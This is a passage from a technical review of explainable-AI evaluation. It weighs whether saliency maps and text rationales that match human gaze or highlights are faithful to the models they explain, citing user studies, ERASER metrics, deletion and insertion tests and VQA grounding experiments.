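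These tests show that the detectors depend on regions people look at and that the saliency maps ranked those regions poorly, but not that the detectors process the regions as people do. A map that marked every vehicle might do as well as the human map, and testing one would show whether gaze adds anything beyond the vehicles' locations. The human map is also the same for both detectors, so it can't explain why one finds a vehicle that the other misses.

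Liu and colleagues then built a method with eight adjustable numbers, which they fitted to make its maps resemble gaze. It starts from the feature maps $A^k$ and the gradients of the score $y^m$ for each detected object $m$:

$$L = G_2 * \sum_m \mathrm{norm}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big(G_1 * \varphi_1\Big(\frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big)\odot \varphi_2(A^k)\Big)\Big)$$

This multiplies the gradients and feature maps position by position ($\odot$), whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradients first. $G_1$ and $G_2$ are blurs with adjustable width and strength. $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ weight positive and negative values separately. The function "norm" divides each object's map by its total so large vehicles don't dominate.

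On new street scenes, the fitted maps had a Pearson correlation of about 0.7 with gaze. They were also more faithful than the existing saliency maps, again except on deletion for Faster R-CNN. On COCO photographs containing 80 kinds of object, the same eight numbers gave a deletion score of 0.756, compared with 0.741 for Grad-CAM (higher is better here).

Nearly all of the improvement came from blurring. For YOLO-v5s, the blurs alone raised the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081 and the correlation with gaze from 0.36 to 0.67. The full method reached 0.084 and 0.69. Gaze maps are smooth, so fitting a method to them makes it blur, and fitting it to shuffled gaze maps might have much the same effect. Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time but did not replace the human maps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on where people looked.

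Similarity to gaze also poorly predicted which individual maps were faithful. Across images, the correlation between a saliency map's similarity to gaze and its insertion score was 0.18 for YOLO-v5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. The correlations with deletion scores were slightly negative and not statistically significant for both models.

With image classifiers, human attention maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, which may be why fitting the explanation method to human maps generally made it less faithful. Maps from people explaining a label were more faithful than maps from people just naming the object. Liu and colleagues suggest that people look only at what they need to name an object, but look for all the relevant evidence when they explain a label. A classifier can use all of that evidence at once, so a map from someone who recognised a lion by its face would leave out much of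 what the classifier used.

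## User studies: whether maps that match people help people

A strong argument for grading maps by human agreement is that explanations are made for people, so one that nobody can follow is useless however accurate it is. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) give the extreme example of listing all of a classifier's parameters, which would be entirely faithful but too complex to learn from. On this view, plausibility should come first, and faithfulness matters only for explanations that people can already understand.

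Ayyar and colleagues take a slightly weaker position, calling plausibility "equally important" and arguing that a map can give users valuable insights even if it isn't strictly faithful. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, start from the idea that a good explanation method should pick out important features much as people do, so they looked for people whose attention was worth imitating. Their 62 participants viewed photographs and typed why each label fit, and two data scientists rated the explanations. Participants whose gaze covered more of the object's features tended to explain better (a partial correlation of 0.48, controlling for English proficiency), so the researchers built their human attention maps from that group's fixations.

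Both studies compared maps with gaze, but neither had people use the maps. The argument also requires that maps matching human attention help the people who use them. User studies have measured this help by whether people like a map, trust the model, or can predict what the model will do. These outcomes can conflict. *Graphionale* (2026) tested diagrams of a language model's reasoning, not saliency maps. On visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with diagrams than with text, but the diagrams made them worse at judging when to trust the model. On verbal puzzles, the diagrams helped people catch errors, but people liked the diagrams less.

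### Whether people like the map

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) tested how well human attention maps predict people's opinions of an explanation. For each photograph, ten people marked the areas that best represented the object. The researchers added up these markings to make a layered map, in which a cat's face, for example, can count for more than its back. They then recruited 200 people to rate Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs from 1 to 10 by "how good" the explanation was.

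The ratings correlated at 0.428 with how closely the heatmaps matched the layered maps, and at 0.268 with how closely they matched plain object outlines. Knowing which parts of the animal people consider important therefore helps predict their ratings. But closeness to the layered maps accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings (the square of 0.428), and closeness to the outlines for about 7%.

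Appearance also affected the ratings. People rated Grad-CAM's smooth blobs higher than the blocky maps of another method, LIME, and closeness to the human maps did not explain the difference. They were stricter about heatmaps that missed part of the animal than about ones that spilled onto the background. This leniency is a problem because a highlighted background can be the first sign that the model is using a shortcut. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, raters can't tell whether an explanation is accurate.

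In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected far more ratings and trained a program to predict them. Twenty-four annotators gave 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods by answering six questions. The first three were whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves, whether it could be trusted, and whether it was easy to understand. The program, PASTA-score, uses a vision-language model to encode the photograph with the heatmap drawn over it, and a small network predicts the rating from that encoding.

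For images and methods not used in training, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings on the first question, 0.49 on the second and 0.25 on the third. Individual annotators reached 0.84, 0.84 and 0.72. The annotators' figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared each annotator with the most common of five ratings, which seem to include the annotator's own.

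Similarity to gaze and predicted human ratings can rank methods differently. In a 2024 preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared PASTA-score with the results from a program that Yang and colleagues had trained to imitate human gaze. The two rankings of three methods agreed only in placing guided backprop last, though the preprint describes them as consistent. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, did much better than Grad-CAM when judged by the gaze program (errors of 0.442 and 0.703, respectively), but Grad-CAM had a slightly higher PASTA-score (3.150 against 3.113).

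The researchers also changed RISE to favour maps that people would like. RISE tries many random masks and weights each one by the class score $S_{\text{class}}$ that the classifier gives to the masked image. They mixed this with the predicted rating $S_{\text{PASTA}}$:

$$w = \lambda\,S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{class}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the classifier's response no longer mattered, and the maps began to mark invented regions and leave out real ones. In one of two examples, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. In the other, faithfulness hardly changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimising only for human preferences neglects how the model behaves.

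A map can also look convincing but fail the sanity checks that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Researchers still use people's ratings as evidence that their maps are good. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports differences in how sufficient and trustworthy people found maps from differently trained networks, all with p-values below $10^{-10}$. These p-values show that the differences in ratings were not due to chance, but they don't show that the maps helped anyone make a better decision.

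### Whether people trust the model

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of language models' written reasoning, cites research showing that people's reported trust does not reliably predict their behaviour. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) measured trust more directly, by asking crowd workers to predict whether a VQA model would be right. The workers saw a photograph and a question, but not the model's answer. One group also saw a heatmap of the model's attention weights. Five workers judged each question, and they earned a larger bonus for more accurate predictions.

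The heatmaps did not help. Workers predicted correctly 57.18% of the time without them and 56.87% with them, where guessing would give about 50%. The two groups made 3,300 and 3,000 predictions, so the difference has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The heatmaps could therefore have had a small benefit but not a large one.

Ray and colleagues then compared the heatmaps with the VQA-HAT maps for the same questions. The more closely a heatmap matched the human map, the more often workers expected a correct answer. But the heatmaps matched the human maps about equally well whether the model was right or wrong, with an average rank correlation of 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. For example, when asked what kind of truck was in a photograph, the model attended to the truck but answered "pickup" instead of "dump truck". Plausible maps therefore led workers to trust the model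 when it was no more likely to be right.

More human-like maps would give users little more help in recognising a wrong answer. The researchers also trained a module to predict human attention maps, and its maps correlated with the VQA-HAT maps at 0.57 when the model was right and 0.54 when it was wrong. These maps would easily rank first in a comparison based on human agreement, even though they match human attention almost as well when the model is wrong as when it is right.

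They had more success with error maps, which mark regions where the model is likely to fail. To make these, they trained a second network to predict the VQA model's mistakes and applied Grad-CAM to it. They combined the error maps with either the human-like maps or the map from the attention head whose agreement with people differed most between right and wrong answers. The table gives the share of predictions that workers got right.

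| What workers saw besides the question and photograph | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Selected attention head and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

With the selected head and the error map, the share of failures that workers recognised rose by 11 percentage points, but they also doubted more of the correct answers. The paper's summary describes the overall improvement as 30%, but accuracy rose by only about three percentage points.

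Ray and colleagues also describe a map that could teach users when to trust the model but nothing about how it works. The map marks the centre of the image when the second network predicts that the model will answer correctly, and random places when it predicts a mistake. On their automatic measure of helpfulness, this map scored 14.51, while the best of the real attention maps scored below 4.

### Whether people can predict the model

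Colin and colleagues ruled out this kind of hint by removing the maps before the test. Participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers, and most also saw a saliency map for each one. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. Each participant did this three times. The researchers divided the accuracy of people trained with maps by that of people trained without them:

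$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{trained with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{trained without maps})}$$

The experiments involved 1,150 people. About 240 per scenario passed the screening, or roughly 30 for each type of map. In the first scenario, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions, averaged over the three tests.

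| Map seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Visually prominent areas, classifier not used | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Input gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, raising participants' accuracy by 21 points. This result is a serious problem for grading maps by their agreement with human ones. The classifier relied on the background, so an accurate map would match a human attention map badly, as with the boat classifier that relied on water. Colin and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not score the maps against human ones. But participants could learn about the background only from maps that differed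 from what they expected, and a map that highlighted the animal would have reinforced their mistake.

The maps of visually prominent areas, which did not use the classifier, served as a control. Participants who saw these maps did worse than those without maps on the dogs and the foxes, but slightly better on the leaves. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the results don't support this as a general rule.

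None of the methods significantly helped people predict the fox classifier's outputs. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the classifier is using their shape, size or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. Maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and the foxes' regions were very similar. If this explanation is right, neither a more plausible map nor a more faithful one would help much in such cases.

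Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods were most useful either. Across the methods and scenarios, utility was only weakly, and possibly negatively, related to scores on a standard deletion test. Faithfulness may still matter, since the comparison has only six methods per scenario and deletion tests measure faithfulness imperfectly. But developers can't replace human agreement with a deletion score and assume that users will benefit.

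Other studies also found little benefit. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some features that a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

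People's sense of how well they can predict a system is also an imperfect guide to how well they actually can. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that people who had predicted a system correctly did not rate it as significantly more predictable than people who had not. In a separate analysis, however, these ratings did help predict who was correct.

### Whether people make better decisions

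*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) directly tested whether scores based on human annotations predict how much a map helps. In the study, 320 lay participants decided whether an image classifier's answers were right. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. Each participant made 30 scored decisions. Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's top answer and its confidence, and most also received one of four aids.

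Two of the aids were saliency maps, from Grad-CAM and from extremal perturbation, which searches for a region that maximises the score of the predicted class. The third was a map of the most prominent object, made by a program that did not use the classifier. The fourth was a set of three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the image. The classifier was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on the rest, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Participants' average accuracy was as follows:

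| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM helped people barely more than a map that ignored the classifier, and similar photographs helped significantly more than either. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with the classifier's confidence alone.

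The results for ImageNet look better when the researchers leave out the altered photographs and weight the others by how often such cases occur. The classifier alone was right 80.79% of the time, people who saw its confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.77% of the time. The map of the most prominent object also produced this improvement, so a heatmap did not need to contain information about the classifier to help. People with that map tended to reject answers more often, which helped when the classifier was wrong.

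Nguyen and colleagues then scored the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps against boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between the maps' scores and people's accuracy was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for intersection over union and 0.15 for a test of whether a box around the map overlapped enough with the human-drawn box. For extremal perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

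The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because the measure of accuracy was noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. Judging from the number of participants and decisions, each photograph received about two answers for each type of map, so accuracy on a photograph would often be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers calculated the correlations only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For these, the right decision was always to accept its answer, so a well-placed map could help just by making people more willing to agree. The correlations can't show whether such a map leads people to accept wrong answers too. Other results from the study suggest this is a risk. The heatmaps often marked the main object whether or not the classifier was right, and people who saw explanations tended to accept more answers, except those shown the map of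 the most prominent object. On the altered dog photographs, adding a heatmap or similar photographs tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes.

Even people experienced with saliency maps may not benefit from them. In a small follow-up, five machine-learning researchers using Grad-CAM made the right decision 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for six who saw similar photographs. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, also found that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than saliency maps, although the results depended on the task. Maps designed for a particular application did better than standard ones.

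None of these experiments isolates the effect of plausibility, because their maps also differed in faithfulness, smoothness or size. A better test would use pairs of equally faithful and equally smooth maps for the same predictions, with one map in each pair closer to human attention. The same participants could rate the maps, decide which answers to accept and predict the model's answers to new images. Some of the model's answers would have to be wrong, since otherwise a map that only made people more trusting would look helpful.

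## Text explanations graded against highlighted words

Researchers also grade explanations of text classifiers against human annotations. An annotator highlights the words that justify a label, such as "superb" in a positive film review. These words are the human rationale, and the words that an explanation method ranks highest are the model's rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets of human rationales into one benchmark. It scored agreement with people and faithfulness separately instead of treating one as evidence of the other.

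### Overlap with the highlighted words

The benchmark's tasks include classifying film reviews, checking factual claims and drawing conclusions from reports of clinical trials. If a method selects particular words, precision ($P$) is the share of its words that people highlighted, and recall ($R$) is the share of the highlighted words that it selected. The token F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

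If people highlighted four words and the method selected five, including three of those four, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues also score whole passages, counting a match when the intersection over union, a measure borrowed from computer vision, exceeds 0.5. For methods that give every word a value, they use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is highest when all the highlighted words rank above the rest.

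How much people highlight depends on how much evidence researchers ask for. The original film-review rationales did not always cover all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected new ones that did. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that the average share of highlighted words was 7.2% in the original rationales and 31.4% in the new ones. A method that found all the evidence would look imprecise against the original highlights, just as a saliency map covering a whole cat would if people had marked only its head.

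### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two faithfulness scores measure how the model responds when it loses part of the text. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for text $x$, $r$ the model's rationale, and $x\setminus r$ the text without those words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)-m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)-m(r)$$

High comprehensiveness means removing the rationale greatly lowers the model's confidence. Low sufficiency means the rationale alone keeps the confidence high, so a lower score is better despite the name.

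Suppose a classifier gives "A superb and wonderful film from Pixar" a 0.90 probability of being positive, mostly because it has seen many positive reviews of Pixar films. A person highlights "superb" and "wonderful". Two explanation methods might then score as follows:

| Rationale | Token F1 | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
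| "superb", "wonderful" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "Pixar" | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The first rationale matches the person's highlighted words exactly, but the second is more faithful to the model. The boat classifier that relied on water is the equivalent case for images.

Comprehensiveness can be low even when a model uses the words in a rationale. If "superb" and "wonderful" were each enough for a positive label, removing only one would hardly change the probability. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. These percentages don't depend on the human data, unlike their single cut-off for each dataset, which was the average length of its human rationales.

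They compared several explanation methods on the same network for each dataset. One was LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. These are the results for film reviews, commonsense questions (CoS-E) and e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another:

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
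|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| CoS-E | Attention weights | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| | Random order | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | Attention weights | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random order | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

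LIME beat attention weights on both faithfulness scores in all seven datasets, but attention weights agreed better with people's highlights in five. Ranking the methods by human agreement would have put the less faithful one first in those five. However, LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness scores because it is built from the model's responses to altered text, which is close to what those scores measure. The agreement scores on CoS-E are also weak evidence about either method, since a random order reached 0.594.

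Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four language models to classify texts and then pick the words that supported their answers. For English film reviews, agreement with people was mostly moderate, with a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 is chance. For claims about climate change, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24. Much of that low score reflects the difficulty of the annotation, since the human annotators agreed with one another at just 0.36.

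Brandl and Eberle then masked words in film reviews and news articles. Masking the words the models had picked affected their answers at least as much as masking the words people had highlighted. Masking the first few picked words also had more effect than masking the top words from two attribution methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation. The second comparison favours the picked words, because the researchers ordered them by their measured effect on the model but used the attribution methods' own order for the other words. The effect was smaller when they masked the picked words in random order.

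The attribution methods often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text. A person wouldn't highlight that marker as evidence, but the model may rely on it to process the input, so its high rank is not necessarily an error.

### Why faithfulness tests should not use human answer keys

Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations of wrong predictions to meet the same standard as explanations of right ones, which is difficult when explanations are graded against words people highlighted. If a model calls a positive review negative because it contains the word "war", a faithful method should mark "war", but nobody would highlight that word as evidence of a negative review.

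Tests that alter the input also work for wrong answers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports such tests on vision-language models separately for right and wrong answers. On the MMStar benchmark, the best explanation method scored 0.603 for right answers and 0.591 for wrong ones when the researchers restored parts of the image in the method's order of importance.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it. Yang, Du and Hu (2019) warn in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that if researchers pursue human satisfaction too far, explanations may persuade users instead of explaining the system.

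Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn from the highlights when to trust the model, but not how it reached its answers. The same is true of the map Ray and colleagues described, which marks the centre of the image when the VQA model is likely to be right.

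The argument does not rule out Yang and Kim's answer key, which describes how the model behaves rather than what people expect from it. They trained classifiers to use either the object or the scene, and confirmed this by removing the object and the scene in turn.

In some models, one network selects words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat the selected words as faithful rationales by construction and score only their overlap with human highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims without testing them. The design guarantees that the second network used only the selected words, but not that every selected word affected the classification, and it does not explain why the first network chose them.

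Jacovi and Goldberg point out a weakness of removal tests, which assume that each part of the input contributes independently. In "not good", removing "not" reverses the meaning, so no single importance value for "good" describes its effect both with and without "not". Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it simplifies the model. They therefore recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, since a single counterexample cannot show whether it is faithful enough to be useful.

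### Deletion and insertion tests on images

The main parts of ERASER have counterparts in research on saliency maps:

| Text | Images |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Human attention maps or object outlines |
| Token and passage overlap | Pointing game and intersection over union |
| Comprehensiveness | Deletion test |
| Sufficiency | Insertion test |

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the deletion and insertion tests, and Shen ran versions of them with the VQA-HAT maps. Deletion removes pixels from the image in the order the map ranks them, while insertion restores them in that order to a blurred image. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the model's probability for the class as the pixels change. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion.

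The scores are closely related to those for text. Suppose the researchers use $n$ equal steps, and $r_k$ is the part of the input ranked highest at step $k$. The areas under the deletion and insertion curves are approximately

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}m(x\setminus r_k), \qquad I=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}m(r_k)$$

Average comprehensiveness is then $m(x)-D$, and average sufficiency is $m(x)-I$. ERASER's steps are unequal, so its averages give more weight to the highest-ranked words. The VQA-HAT check, in which people answered questions from partly sharpened images, was a sufficiency test on humans.

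Petsiuk and colleagues argue that these tests are fairer than object boxes when a classifier recognises cars partly by the road. Their method, RISE, beat Grad-CAM on both tests with ResNet50 (0.108 against 0.123 for deletion and 0.727 against 0.677 for insertion). It scored below class activation mapping in the pointing game on VOC (88.9% against 90.6%). The tests used different photographs, so this is only weak evidence that the measures disagree. RISE also builds its maps from the model's responses to masked images, which gives it the same kind of advantage that LIME has on text.

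### Where the parallel fails

Unlike a pixel, a word usually means something by itself. Removing scattered pixels can disrupt an image everywhere without removing any particular object. Brinner and Zarrieß found that integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness of the methods they tried on a ResNet-101 classifier, which they attribute to its maps picking out individual pixels all over the image. Words also depend on their neighbours, as in "not good", but a phrase or sentence is a much clearer unit than a group of pixels.

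Blanking part of an image can also introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may see an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. Starting the insertion test from a blurred image reduces this problem, but they still use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image. Insertion from a black background also tends to favour maps that are more spread out.

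Deleting a word often leaves a readable sentence, but the text can become unnatural, especially when only a few words remain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many researchers replace deleted tokens with a neutral one for this reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says a removal test is valid only if the model's training included such altered inputs. Even then, tests can treat methods unequally. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual scores may penalise a method simply because its importance values cause the test to remove a different amount of information.

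The human data also differ, because highlighting is deliberate and follows instructions, while gaze is largely involuntary and includes the search for evidence. The mouse-based maps in VQA-HAT and ClickMe are closer to highlighting in this respect. In e-SNLI, for example, the instructions required annotators to highlight words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but let them highlight words only in the second if neither followed from the other.

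The difference between gaze and highlighted words may matter less for ranking explanation methods than for judging a single explanation. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024) found that explanation methods ranked similarly whether they were compared with people's gaze as they read and answered questions or with the words those people highlighted. Both rankings measure plausibility, so their agreement does not show that the top method was faithful.

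### Showing a VQA model only some of the objects

A VQA model that takes a list of detected objects avoids some of the problems with pixels, because researchers can shorten the list without leaving a blank patch. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, ran each model three times per question, with all the objects, only the relevant ones and only the irrelevant ones. GQA's annotations determined which objects were relevant. If the three answers are $a_{\text{all}}$, $a_{\text{rel}}$ and $a_{\text{irrel}}$, the model counts as well grounded on that question when

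$$a_{\text{rel}}=a_{\text{all}} \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{irrel}}\neq a_{\text{all}}$$

For example, a well-grounded model asked the colour of a bus should keep its answer if it is given only the bus, and change it if it is given everything except the bus.

These conditions resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but a question must meet both. Reich and colleagues found that UpDown often gave its answer nearly the same probability as before when it was shown only the relevant objects, and also when it was shown only the irrelevant ones. A model that ignored the image would do the same and still get a good sufficiency score. Reich and colleagues check whether the answer changes instead of measuring its probability, because a tiny drop in probability can change the answer, while a large drop may not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also counts changed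 predictions to score explanations of text models.

| Model | Accuracy | Well-grounded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| UpDown | 55.5% | 25.4% |
| UpDown with HINT | 55.6% | 26.0% |
| UpDown with VisFIS | 57.1% | 32.6% |
| UpDown with another detector's objects | 65.2% | 33.2% |
| OSCAR+ (same detector as the row above) | 70.5% | 26.4% |
| VLR | 57.3% | 36.2% |

The most accurate model, OSCAR+, was well grounded on only about a quarter of the questions. VLR, which was designed to prioritise grounding over accuracy, had the best grounding. HINT hardly changed UpDown's result, but switching to another object detector raised it by almost eight points. Reich and colleagues therefore advise caution when comparing models that use different detectors.

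The test needs no saliency map, so an inaccurate explanation method cannot cause a low score. It also uses the annotations to examine what the model relies on rather than to grade an explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection does not apply in the same way.

But the annotations can still be incomplete. If a question asks about the colour of a football player's jersey and GQA marks one player, the irrelevant set may include teammates in the same jersey. The model can then fail the test by correctly keeping its answer. It can also keep its answer by chance. A model that guessed evenly on yes/no questions once the relevant objects were missing would do so about half the time, so a score of 100% is not realistic.

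Reich and colleagues also found that grounding mattered more when answer frequencies differed from those in training. Their ratios of right to wrong answers imply that UpDown then answered about 44% of well-grounded questions correctly and 30% of the others, compared with about 57% and 53% when the frequencies were familiar. This fits the idea that a poorly grounded model falls back on common answers, although some questions may be easier both to ground and to answer.

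### One method for text and images

Brinner and Zarrieß applied the same explanation method, MaRC, to text and images. It gives every word or pixel a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the input $x$ with an uninformative input $b$ in two ways:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)b, \qquad \tilde{x}^c=(1-\lambda)x+\lambda b$$

The first mixture keeps what the mask marks, and the second keeps everything else. For text, $b$ consists of padding tokens, the fillers that bring texts to the same length. For images, the researchers average over several choices, since a classifier might treat any one plain background as evidence. They then search for the mask that minimises

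$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x},c)+\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}^c,c)+\Omega_\lambda+\Omega_\sigma$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's support for class $c$. The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness. $\Omega_\lambda$ keeps the mask small, and $\Omega_\sigma$ encourages neighbouring words or pixels to have similar values. Images need a further term that penalises differences between adjacent pixels.

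Brinner and Zarrieß compared the results with human rationales only for text, using ERASER's film reviews:

| Method | Token F1 | Passage F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without $\Omega_\sigma$ | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC's explanations matched the words people highlighted better than those of any other method tested. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the prediction changes, did better than MaRC on both faithfulness scores. Both methods have an advantage on those scores, because MaRC optimises quantities similar to the ones being scored and Shapley sampling measures similar changes.

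Much of the agreement on passages came from $\Omega_\sigma$, since removing this term cut passage F1 by almost half but barely changed either faithfulness score. People highlight phrases, so a method biased toward phrases will match their highlights better even if it describes the model no more accurately. For the vehicle detectors that Liu and colleagues studied, by contrast, smoother maps were also more faithful.

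On ImageNet photographs, MaRC had the best sufficiency score for both classifiers, although its lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet-101 was only 0.001. Several other methods scored higher on comprehensiveness.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}$ also changes which parts of an image the mask covers. For one photograph of an animal, Brinner and Zarrieß first used the probability of the correct class relative to all the others, and the mask covered only the head and tail, which distinguished the animal from similar ones. When they gave most of the weight to the evidence for that class alone, the mask covered much more of the body. A person's outline of the animal would match the second mask better, although the first could explain just as faithfully why the classifier chose that class over the others.
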